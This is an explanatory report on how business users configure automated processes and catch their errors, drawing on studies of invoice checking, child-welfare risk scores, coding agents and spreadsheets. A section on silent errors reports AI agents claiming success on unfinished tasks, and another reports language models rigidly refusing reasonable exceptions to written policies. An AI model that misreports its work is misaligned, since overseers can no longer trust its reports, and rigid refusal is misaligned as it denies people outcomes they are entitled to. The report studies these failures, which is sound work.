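# How business users oversee automated processes by configuring them and handling exceptions

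## Automated processes, exceptions and the people who oversee them

Firms use software for much of their routine work, such as paying suppliers, setting prices, settling insurance claims and scheduling orders. The staff responsible for the results often come from the business side. An end user is a person who works with an automated process and knows the business task but has no training in building software. End users oversee the process partly by configuring it, which means setting the rules, limits and instructions that determine its decisions, and partly by handling the cases it cannot finish. How well this works depends a good deal on which mistakes reach a person.

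*AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Fournier and colleagues, 2022) uses "business process" to mean a collection of tasks that follow a set sequence towards a business goal. Software that turns a paper invoice into digital text performs only one task in such a process. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes the process from order to payment at a corporate accounting office that Suchman studied in 1979. The purchasing department issued an order and sent copies to the supplier, the receiving department and the accountants. Receiving staff ticked off the goods as they arrived. When the invoice came in the post, a clerk matched it with the order and the receiving record and checked price, quantity, tax and part numbers. If everything agreed, the firm paid.

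### From fixed rules to AI agents

Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, trace how software has taken over such steps in waves, starting with the first workflow systems. Workflow software passes each case from one person or program to the next. Rule systems keep the decision logic separate from the rest of the software, so a firm can change a payment limit without rewriting the payment program. Robotic process automation, which spread in the 2010s, imitates a clerk at a keyboard. It opens the email, copies the figures and types them into the accounting system, without changing the underlying programs. Wewerka and Reichert (2020), in *Robotic Process Automation*, reviewed 63 publications on the technique and found only one definition that mentioned people handling exceptions, which came from the standards arm of the IEEE, an engineering association,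 in 2017.

The newest systems are AI agents, language-model systems that use software tools to carry out several steps of a task. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automation, in which software executes tasks exactly as specified, from autonomy, in which an agent chooses how to act within a "frame" of goals and constraints. In the paper's example, a buying agent requests quotations, compares the offers and picks a supplier. The user configures the frame, which leaves more for the agent to decide than a rulebook does.

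A fixed-rule system has to halt or ask a person when it has no procedure for a case, as Dumas and colleagues point out, whereas an agent can improvise. A process that uses agents may therefore stop less often without making correct decisions more often. According to *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026), conventional process governance relies on standardisation and treats deviations as manageable exceptions, but the flexibility that firms want from agents undermines that standardisation.

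### What the user can do

An end user can control such a process in three ways. First, the user configures it, which affects every later case. For example, the head of accounts might allow the software to pay an invoice without review if it matches the order to within 2 per cent. Second, the user can decide exceptions, which are cases that the process stops on and passes to a person. Each decision settles only that case. Third, the user can correct results that the process has already produced. An override replaces the decision in one case or a batch of cases, while a repair changes the configuration or model so that later cases come out differently.

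The process prompts users to act only when it raises an exception. In a straight-through case, which the process completes without a person seeing it, nothing prompts the user to make a correction. Errors in these cases are found only if somebody goes and looks or a supplier complains.

### What each side knows

The reason to involve end users is that they have information the software lacks. Suchman recorded an example in which a clerk had to deal with an overdue invoice for two items of an eight-item order. The original order was missing. The receiving record showed that all eight items had been delivered, but the files held proof of payment for only two others. The remaining four appeared unpaid, yet the supplier said the overdue invoice would complete the order. The clerk eventually noticed that one of the paid invoices was a "page 2" and that the tax on it was too high for the goods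 it listed. The firm had already paid for the other four items, which were on the missing first page. Her supervisor told her to call the supplier and offer to pay the overdue invoice in exchange for that page.

A matching program would have stopped on this invoice, correctly. Nothing in the written procedure would have resolved it.

Some of what users know has never been written down. In *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, Strong and Miller (1995) studied order processing at a large American electronics manufacturer. Company policy was first come, first served, but staff gave some orders priority based on order size, their experience with the salesperson and an unwritten list of important customers. Experienced staff processed one and a half times as many orders as novices, who had to ask around for this kind of information.

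More generally, written policies leave gaps because nobody can foresee every case. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, put the same hypothetical dilemmas to 303 people and to thirteen language models from 2024 and 2025. In one, a shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer asks to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the people, 72.7 per cent would accept the return, but the models mostly refused. In another, a friend has asked for flour at no more than $10 and it costs $10.01. Here, 92.3 per cent of people would buy it, but again the models mostly would not. People became stricter as the breach grew, while the models refused almost regardless of its size. Training OpenAI models on as few as 50 human explanations brought them closer to human judgement, even in unrelated scenarios, so this rigidity can be reduced, and newer models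 may well differ. The study judges the models against the majority's answer, which a firm's finance director might not accept as the standard. Still, a user who writes instructions for an agent cannot assume that it will fill the gaps as a colleague would.

The software's advantage is mostly that it can handle more information than people can. The manufacturer that Strong and Miller studied handled about 100,000 orders a year with about 250 pieces of information in each, or 25 million pieces, which is more than any department could keep track of. Software also applies the same rule to the last order of the day as to the first. But users often don't clearly understand the rules it follows. Strong and Miller worried that this would get worse over time, because staff who see only the hard cases can't learn the job by practicing on easy ones.

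### Exceptions as ordinary work

Exceptions were a routine part of the manufacturer's order processing, and its records do not support the idea that better software will remove them. The firm had intended the process to run with limited human intervention, but it employed 100 people to check and correct orders. Strong and Miller identified eight major types of exception. The rarest affected 1 or 2 per cent of orders and the most common affected all of them, so every order needed some manual work. Even after checking, 8 per cent of orders, or 8,000 a year, left the department with an undetected problem. Most of these problems surfaced in the factory and some at the customer's site.

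These figures need careful interpretation. Strong and Miller count as an exception any case that software cannot process correctly without a person, including wrong results that nothing flagged and staff had to find for themselves. They also studied only one site, drawing on six informants, company records and eight days of observation.

Larger data sets show a similar pattern, though with a looser definition of an exception. In *Exceptions in Business Processes in Relation to Operational Performance*, Dijkman, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2017) analysed the logs of nearly 70,000 cases from five organisations, including a Dutch municipality and a lender. More than 40,000 cases contained an exception, and these generally took longer. But the study counted any case that didn't follow the most common path to its outcome, so a repeated step was enough, and the figure doesn't measure how many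 cases needed a person's decision. Perhaps more telling, the path that most cases took at a consumer electronics company was missing from the official process model.

Some exceptions come from faults that a firm can remove, and the manufacturer was replacing the programs responsible. Others persisted because of conflicts of interest. Sales staff had revenue targets and submitted orders with details missing, and factory staff were glad to start on them when they had no backlog. Company policy forbade changes in the last 30 days before delivery, but customers could always refuse to accept the goods. Building the policy into the software made late changes more laborious, since staff had to re-enter some revised orders from scratch, but did not stop them. A simpler remedy was a code that marked an order as provisional.

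Beyond some point, removing more exceptions is also no longer worth the effort. The manufacturer built a system that assigned about 98 per cent of orders for its mid-range products to the right plants. For large, complex products it accepted 80 per cent and left the remainder to people, because rules for the unusual orders would have been difficult to write and keep up to date. Antunes (2011) similarly argues in *BPM and Exception Handling* that software can deal with the exceptions its designers foresaw, while the rest require human intervention.

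### Where errors start, and why only some stop the process

Errors can enter a process at several points, including through bad input. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent a commercial data service a search with a filter for company size and got 28,417 results. When they wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of the comma the service expected, they got 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. The service had dropped part of the request and returned its usual success code.

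A second source is a wrong rule. The manufacturer's software used a lookup table to assign each component to a plant separately, although components for the same cabinet had to come from the same plant. With AI models, a third source becomes important, which is a wrong prediction or interpretation in a particular case. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database query for a compliance report that runs without errors but counts all transactions, when the question was about those in one jurisdiction.

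Automated processes can become outdated as a business changes. The manufacturer's plant assignments were right when the software was new, but the company later opened and merged plants and was slow to reprogram the software.

Handling an exception can create an error, as happened at Citigroup in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). Sanctions screening had stopped four payments totalling $280. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system, and an employee had to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen whose amount field came pre-filled with fifteen zeros. The employee did not delete the zeros, and a second official assigned to check the entry also missed them. A third employee noticed something odd in the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and no money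 left the bank.

An error stops the process only if a check compares the result with an independent fact. An invoice for twelve chairs fails when the receiving record shows ten. If the buyer typed the wrong price into the order and the supplier billed that price, the two documents agree and the invoice passes. A result based on an outdated table will also pass any check that relies on the same table.

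The first kind of failure is a visible error, a wrong result that comes with a signal such as a failed check or a warning. A silent error triggers no warning and looks normal. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes defects in program code that pass automatic checks from failures that the checks catch. Strong and Miller's manufacturer had software that produced each kind of error. The system that worked out how components fitted together could not complete about 2 per cent of orders, and it reported which ones and why. The plant-assignment system gave wrong answers without flagging them, so staff had to scan every line of every order.

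AI agents can also fail by reporting success when they have not completed the task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), these false reports accounted for 75.8 per cent of failures on a benchmark of everyday app tasks, among agents designed to signal when they had finished. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed one personal-assistant system in daily use, protected by more than 4,000 software tests. People found about 70 per cent of its silent failures by looking at the output, while the automatic checks mostly kept passing. The study had one researcher, covered one system and could not count failures that nobody noticed, but it suggests that more checks of the same sort would not have been enough.

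### An invoice department in numbers

In an invented example, a firm receives 10,000 invoices a month, and its software would handle 400 of them wrongly without human review. The software flags 1,000 invoices for review, including 250 of the 400 it would get wrong. Reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the errors they see (their detection rate) and fix all of those.

| Route | Invoices | Wrong before review | Fixed | Still wrong |
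| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged for review | 1,000 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Straight-through | 9,000 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

Half the errors survive, although the reviewers catch most of what they see. The share that the firm fixes is the product of two rates, the share of errors that the software flags and the detection rate:

250/400 × 0.80 = 0.625 × 0.80 = 0.50

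The flags in this example are fairly good. One in four flagged invoices is wrong, compared with one in 60 of the others. But even perfect reviewers would leave 150 errors in place, because those invoices never reach them. If the software flagged 350 of the 400 errors and reviewers caught the same share of flagged errors as before, 120 errors would remain. The firm could flag that many by lowering the review threshold, the estimated chance of error above which an invoice goes to a person, but reviewers would have more invoices to read.

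The 80 per cent is an assumption. Experiments measure detection rates by showing people results already known to be wrong. The example also assumes that reviewers leave the 750 correct invoices in their queue unchanged. Each correct invoice they changed to an incorrect one would add to the 200.

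## How often users notice that an automated system is wrong

The invoice example assumed that reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the errors they see. Experimental results range from 8 per cent, for one mistake in a computer program, to 82 per cent, for mistyped figures in a table. Many firms depend on reviewers without knowing what share of errors they recognise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields, which found that 74 per cent of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the output.

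### Supervising a coding agent

In an experiment from October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to supervise an AI agent that wrote short programs. All of them knew at least basic Python programming, so they were closer to programmers than to business users. Each person completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, contained a silent error in two and contained a visible error in two. The researchers had deliberately added these "seeded errors" to measure how often people noticed them.

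Participants had to run automatic checks on each program and could hand it over only once it passed. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's program was meant to calculate what each member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them but still passed the checks. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

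Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the error in place (79 per cent), they still rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager therefore could not have identified which programs needed another check by asking these reviewers how confident they were.

The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent errors, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 per cent and the seven advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. Knowing the work itself seems to have helped, which is somewhat encouraging for end users as long as they are checking business results and not code.

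Participants simply trusted the checks in only six of the 71 tasks. In 23 others they went further, but only with generic checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks they tested something the task required, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the error. Participants understood that evidence in 30 cases and fixed the error in 26. They fixed two other errors, one through a generic check and one by reading the code. The largest group of unfixed errors came from tasks in which participants ran only generic checks.

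The experiment gives no comparable detection rate for visible errors. Participants had little chance to miss them, because a comment explained what had gone wrong and nobody could continue until the checks passed. A visible error may have made people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50 per cent) that came in the task right after a visible one, but one of 11 (9 per cent) when a correct task came in between.

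That drop is striking, but the first group had only 12 people and the second only six. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed silent errors about as often before encountering a visible error (39 per cent) as afterwards (40 per cent). The results are therefore at most a hint that one success is enough to make people relax again.

There is better evidence that people can improve. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their programs had been wrong, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. In the second round, more of their checks were relevant and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

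The 39 per cent is an average over six errors, and the share fixed varied widely among them. Participants fixed the refund error in 75 per cent of cases, but they fixed only 8 per cent of the errors in a timetable program that merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. A different set of errors could have produced a very different average.

### Checking figures from company reports

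Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task closer to office work. They recruited 2,784 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

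Participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as the right category in the wrong year. They caught only 31 per cent of figures that broke one of the task's rules, which were at the bottom of every screen. The rules required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes. Participants were evidently much better at comparing two numbers than at applying a definition.

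People also rejected correct results because they lacked knowledge. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it. In a real process, most of these reviewers would have replaced a correct result with a wrong one.

The design of the form had a smaller effect. Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They missed more errors than the others but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. The sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures.

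### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

In one well-documented case, trained staff doing their usual job coped much better with faulty software. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county introduced software that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The workers still made the decision, but if the software scored a child's risk of removal from the home at 18 or more, it flagged the case, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

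The county later discovered that database queries had sometimes returned zeros instead of the true values, so the software had calculated some scores from incorrect information about the family. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were too low and others too high.

The fault created a natural experiment by accidentally showing hotline staff false scores for real children, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose. Afterward, the researchers could recalculate the scores and compare cases that had looked equally risky on the screen but should have had different scores. If workers had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated these cases at the same rate.

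Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the rest. Their choices seem to have been right, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range. Among cases that should have carried a flag, workers investigated about the same share even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

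Workers had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family in the county's records. The fault had affected the score but not the records, so a worker who opened the file saw the correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention that workers had time to read the file and that many had learned the job before the score existed. These explanations are plausible, but the study could not test them.

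The study also does not show that workers recognised the scores as wrong. They may have decided from the call and the file without thinking much about the score. They did not ignore it altogether, since they investigated 71 per cent of the highest-risk cases after the software arrived, up from 58 per cent before. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the fault if the software had displayed the values behind each score. Even if workers make good decisions despite a fault, the software will not be fixed unless someone reports it.

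The comparison has another weakness, which Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined in a 2022 extended version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The researchers could partly predict from a family's data whether its score would be wrong, so the fault did not strike at random. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more obvious trouble than other families with the same correct score, which would have made the workers' job easier than the figures imply.

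The extended analysis also suggests that workers were less sceptical of mistaken flags than the 2020 analysis had implied. In the 2020 analysis, workers investigated 57 per cent of the wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged cases. Fogliato and colleagues instead compared the wrongly flagged cases with similar cases that had no flag. They found that workers investigated the flagged cases more often, and that those investigations were less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 wrongly flagged cases, so this could be chance. If the effect is real, the need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed by making it easier to agree with the software than to disagree.

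### How caseworkers talk about a score

Unlike the Allegheny researchers, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) could study the conversation behind each decision. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, they analysed transcripts of 41 caseworker meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had recently introduced a similar score and randomly assigned which teams could see it. The teams that could see it read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and only then looked at the score.

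When the score agreed with their view, caseworkers moved on, and the researchers found no instance of anyone questioning it. Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the scale, which one caseworker called "useless". When a score disagreed with them, they looked for reasons the software might be wrong. They said it put too much weight on old events or on alcohol, or that it did not account for the current situation. The last point was correct, since the score used only historical data and nothing from the new report.

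The researchers found no statistical link between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. A wrong score would therefore have done little damage, but the same habits would have led caseworkers to dismiss a correct score when they themselves were wrong. The recordings come from one county soon after it adopted the software, and some staff admitted they had not read the training material, so more experienced users might behave differently.

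Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in another county with 4,681 reports. When child-protection teams could consult such a score, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21 per cent, although the teams carried out no more investigations overall and did not simply pick the families with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family. The trial did not measure how teams handled wrong scores, but it shows that people can benefit from a system's output without following it closely, which leaves them room to disagree when it is wrong.

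### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result without looking for evidence against it. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a clerk might pay a duplicate invoice that the software did not flag. It can also lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. The hotline workers largely avoided omission errors but may have made commission errors in the 41 wrongly flagged cases.

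The usual explanation for missed errors is complacency, meaning that people leave the work to the machine and stop paying attention. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) question whether this explains every case. They describe a tool that highlights targets on a radar screen. If it fails to highlight one, even an experienced operator may miss a target that they would have found without the tool. The operator could have searched just as hard but in the wrong places, because they used the highlights to decide where to look.

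The coding experiment fits this more complicated account, because most participants who missed an error had been actively checking. Telling reviewers to try harder may therefore not help much if they don't know what to look for.

Omission errors can also hide faults in the software itself, because a doctor who relies on an alert has little reason to wonder about one that never appears. Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected* reports that researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston identified four malfunctions in the software that gives doctors alerts and advice. The first came to light by chance during a demonstration.

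Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, while having to answer for one's decisions reduces it. Some people instead stop using a system after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than they are. Seeing some errors can still be useful. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of software for selecting job applicants, cites earlier findings that people who saw a system make errors during training later checked its output more thoroughly.

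### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Most people who oversee a good system will see few errors, which makes the remaining ones harder to catch. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had professionals examine the same breast X-rays in two settings. In a laboratory session, half the cases showed cancer. In the other setting, the X-rays were mixed with those of apparently real patients, about 1 per cent of whom had cancer. The professionals missed cancers there that they had found in the laboratory. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, since they had more reason to be careful with patients they believed were real.

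Some of this caution is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80 per cent of wrong invoices and suspects 5 per cent of correct ones. The table gives the results for 1,000 invoices.

| Wrong invoices | Justified suspicions | Mistaken suspicions | Share of suspicions that are justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

In the second case, six out of seven suspicions are false alarms. A reviewer who has to call a supplier about each one will probably start to demand stronger evidence before calling. That avoids many needless calls, but the reviewer will also miss some of the ten real errors. A person's detection rate can therefore change with how common errors are, and a firm that measures it on a test set full of errors will probably overestimate how well the same staff do in daily work.

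The effect also occurs among people without professional training. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that they can miss 40 per cent or more of the targets when these appear in 10 per cent of images or fewer. It also describes seven remedies that other researchers tried, including having people search in pairs and making them slow down. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts with many targets and telling people how they had done, but this also produced more false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), rewarding people for finding rare targets reduced the effect.

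All these studies involved searching images, and the size of the effect in reading invoices is unknown. In the earlier example, errors are much rarer among the firm's straight-through invoices than among its flagged ones. If the effect carries over, a clerk checking a sample of the straight-through invoices would be more likely to miss the errors in it.

Noticing errors could become harder over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires, and that people end up least prepared for rare events.

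### Expecting errors and being paid to find them

Barbara Klein, an information systems researcher, and her colleagues began studying the same problem with business data in the 1990s. None of this work involved AI. They first interviewed 25 professionals, including actuaries and inventory managers. Klein (1998) reports in *User Detection of Errors in Data* that the number of errors these people expected was linked to how well they said they detected them.

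In later experiments, students calculated pension benefits from personnel data containing deliberately planted errors. In the first, Klein, Goodhue and Davis (1997, *Can Humans Detect Errors in Data?*) gave some students a memo saying that the client's data usually contained many errors, and gave others a memo saying that it was mostly clean. They also varied what students had to do for a chance to win $100. A prize that depended mainly on finding errors raised the detection rate. Klein's later summary of the results (2001, *Incentives, Base Rate Expectations, and False Alarms*) reports no such effect for the memo.

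In the second experiment, students learned about the error rate by first processing a set of data in which either 30 per cent or 4 per cent was wrong. This time, both their expectations and the prize affected detection. Klein (2001) concludes in *Detecting errors in data* that expectations affect detection when people form them through direct experience. Warning users that the system can make mistakes may therefore help less than giving them some practice at finding them.

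However, rewards could also lead to false alarms. Students who had worked with the nearly clean data and could then win a prize for finding errors marked an average of more than seven correct values as wrong, compared with fewer than one in each of the other eight groups. People who are rewarded for finding errors, and can't find many, seem to begin seeing them where there are none. In the first experiment, a penalty for false alarms lowered the share of correct values that students marked as wrong from 5 to 3 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant.

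Beck and colleagues got different results with their online participants. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of them had no consistent effect. The sum was small, but the researchers also suggest that participants were already doing their best and found some of the tables too hard. Starting with three wrong figures in a row made no difference either. Nobody told participants that those figures were wrong, so anyone who missed them gained no experience of finding errors.

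A later study, *Detection and correction of data errors* (Klein, 2007), found that experienced consulting actuaries were effective at detecting errors in the data they used. Incentives and the importance of the error affected how they went about it. For example, an actuary has more reason to investigate a wrong date of birth that changes a pension than a misspelt street name.

### What separates the successes from the failures

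The hotline workers had information that did not depend on the faulty score. Many of the coding participants who missed errors had no such information, because they relied on checks the program had already passed or asked the agent to check its own work. An accounts clerk is in a similar position if the software shows only its own summary of an invoice, without the receiving record.

A visible signal partly makes up for missing evidence because it shows people that something is wrong and often where. Without one, they need to know the task well enough to work out what might have failed. The gap between the detection rates for figures from the wrong cell (77 per cent) and broken rules (31 per cent) is probably the most useful result for a firm. People can catch a figure from the wrong cell just by comparing carefully, but to catch a broken rule they need to know what the figure is supposed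 to mean, and displaying the rule at the bottom of the screen is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

The evidence on time is weaker. Coding participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but part of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error. Online participants who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. A clerk who has to approve several hundred invoices in a day has about a minute for each, which is enough to compare two numbers but not to reconstruct a missing order.

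No experiment has varied all four of these conditions separately. The hotline workers and actuaries, who were doing their own jobs, did better than most of the students and online participants, but they also had better information and more at stake, so it is uncertain how much of their success came from knowing the work.

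## Writing the rules, limits and instructions

A mistake in the configuration can recur in thousands of cases that no one reviews, while a reviewer who misses a wrong invoice lets through one error. End users can configure a process in several ways, from setting a single number to writing a page of instructions for an AI agent. They always leave some things unstated, and the system applies its defaults to those without prompting the user.

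### Limits

A numerical limit, such as "pay without review up to $1,000", lets the user state in one figure how much risk to accept. The software's defaults determine whether an invoice for exactly $1,000 qualifies, whether tax counts towards the total, and whether the limit applies to each invoice or to everything a supplier bills in a month. If it applies to each invoice, a supplier can collect $3,000 without review by sending three invoices.

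Percentage limits are harder to judge. The head of accounts in the earlier example let the software pay any invoice that matched its order to within 2 per cent. That allows a difference of $2 on a $100 order and $10,000 on a $500,000 order. A user who set the limit with small orders in mind, such as stationery, would probably not have agreed to $10,000.

Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, give an example of a mistake in a rule's threshold. A company pays 5 per cent commission on sales of $1,500 or more and 3 per cent on anything less. Someone writing the formula types "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", so a salesperson who sells exactly $1,500 gets $45 instead of $75. The mistake is easy to miss because the formula gives the right commission for every other sales figure. Poon and colleagues add that nobody can tell from the formula whether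 its author mistyped the policy or misunderstood it. This matters because someone who misunderstood the policy may have made the same mistake elsewhere.

### Decision tables

A decision table lets the user combine several conditions. Each row is a rule that applies to any invoice meeting all the row's conditions. In this invented example, "changed" means the bank account on the invoice differs from the one in the firm's records.

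| Rule | Supplier | Amount | Bank account | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Known | Up to $1,000 | Any | Pay |
| 2 | Any | Any | Changed | Hold and call the supplier |
| 3 | Known | Over $1,000 | Unchanged | Send to the buyer's manager |
| 4 | New | Over $1,000 | Unchanged | Send to the head of accounts |

Each rule looks sensible by itself. Rule 1 prevents delays to routine bills. Rule 2 protects against a fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier and asks the firm to pay into a new account. To see how the rules work together, the user can list every combination of conditions. Three conditions with two possible values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

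| Supplier | Amount | Bank account | Rules that apply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Up to $1,000 | Unchanged | 1 | Pay |
| Known | Up to $1,000 | Changed | 1 and 2 | **Conflict** |
| Known | Over $1,000 | Unchanged | 3 | Manager |
| Known | Over $1,000 | Changed | 2 | Hold |
| New | Up to $1,000 | Unchanged | None | **No rule** |
| New | Up to $1,000 | Changed | 2 | Hold |
| New | Over $1,000 | Unchanged | 4 | Head of accounts |
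| New | Over $1,000 | Changed | 2 | Hold |

If a known supplier sends a small invoice with a changed bank account, rule 1 pays it and rule 2 holds it. If a new supplier sends a small invoice with an unchanged account, no rule applies.

The software determines what happens to these invoices. Some systems apply the first row that matches, in which case this firm would pay the criminal. Others report the conflict. An invoice that no rule covers might become an exception, or the software might apply a default action, which in the worst case is to pay. The user can remove the conflict by restricting rule 1 to unchanged accounts, and can add a last row that sends all remaining invoices to a person.

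The conflict comes from the word "any" in rule 1. Whoever wrote the rule was thinking about suppliers and amounts, and probably never considered bank accounts.

Listing the combinations by hand works only for small tables. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, so larger tables need software. Even then, the list shows only conflicts and gaps. If the user types $10,000 instead of $1,000 throughout, each combination has the same rules as before, so nothing in the list looks wrong.

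### If-then rules

An if-then rule links a trigger to an action, such as "if an invoice arrives, notify the buyer". Services such as Zapier and Microsoft Flow let people without programming skills connect their office software this way. Most research on the mistakes people make with these rules comes from studies in which online participants write rules for lights and heating in smart homes. Business users know their own work better than these participants know the homes in the studies, but they face the same problems with timing.

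Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, distinguish events, which happen at one moment, from states, which last for a while. An invoice arriving is an event, and a supplier being on the approved list is a state. They asked 42 online participants, about half of whom had never programmed, to write rules for set tasks. One task was to send themselves an email on days when they got to work by 9:00. Only 12 of the 42 wrote a rule that worked. Half wrote "if I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which sends the email only if they arrive at exactly 9:00, not if they arrive earlier.

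In another task, the heating had to come on when the temperature outside fell below 40 degrees Fahrenheit and stay off otherwise. Thirty-three participants wrote the rule that turned it on, but only six also wrote one to turn it off. Some may have expected the heating to stop by itself. When the researchers showed participants a rule that turned up the thermostat if it was snowing, 15 of the 42 thought it would turn off again when the snow stopped. An accounts department could make the same mistake by writing a rule that blocks payments when a dispute begins but no rule that releases them when it ends.

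People also disagree about what a finished rule means. Huang and Cakmak asked 60 other participants when a rule would run if its trigger was "it is raining and it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm". The most popular answer, chosen by 38 per cent, was that it could run at any time while both conditions were true. A colleague who reads through a user's rules may therefore approve them while expecting them to do something else. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), 153 online participants predicted what rules would do, and most of the ten types of fault studied made their predictions worse.

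Huang and Cakmak made these tasks difficult on purpose, to expose ambiguities. They mention earlier work by Ur and colleagues in which users created a given set of rules correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy seems to depend heavily on the task, so a single error rate for if-then rules would not mean much. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023) asked 447 online participants to write policies for a smart home. More than 90 per cent wrote a suitable policy in some scenarios, and nobody did in others.

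Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, examined whether commercial services protect users from such mistakes. In January 2019 they tested eight services, including Zapier and Microsoft Flow, for nine types of error. All eight let users write contradictory rules and accidentally leave out the rule that reverses an action. The services may have improved since.

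A forgotten condition is a harder problem. In one example from Palekar and colleagues, a user writes a rule to turn off the porch light at 11 pm, then comes home late and finds the porch dark. The rule should have applied only when the user was at home. The rule is valid, so software can't tell that a condition is missing without knowing what the user wanted. Rule 1 in the invoice table has the same flaw, and it caused a visible conflict only because somebody had also written rule 2.

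### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets let users express almost any calculation, such as a schedule of discounts or a forecast of payments. They also do a lot automatically. A spreadsheet typically treats an empty cell as zero in a sum, and when the user copies a formula, it adjusts the formula's cell references, which causes errors if one of them should have stayed the same.

Researchers have measured spreadsheet errors for decades and have more evidence on them than on errors in any other form of configuration. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) brings together 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets. On average, 3.9 per cent of cells were wrong. Professional programmers make mistakes at a similar rate, in 1.9 to 3.7 per cent of lines across four large collections of industry data.

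The trouble is that a final figure may depend on many cells. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the formula for the chance that a spreadsheet contains at least one error, where *p* is the share of formulas that are wrong and *n* is the number of different formulas:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 3.9 per cent of formulas are wrong, the chance of at least one error is 63 per cent for 25 formulas and 98 per cent for 100. These figures are rough because they assume that errors occur independently, and a person who misunderstands something is likely to get several formulas wrong.

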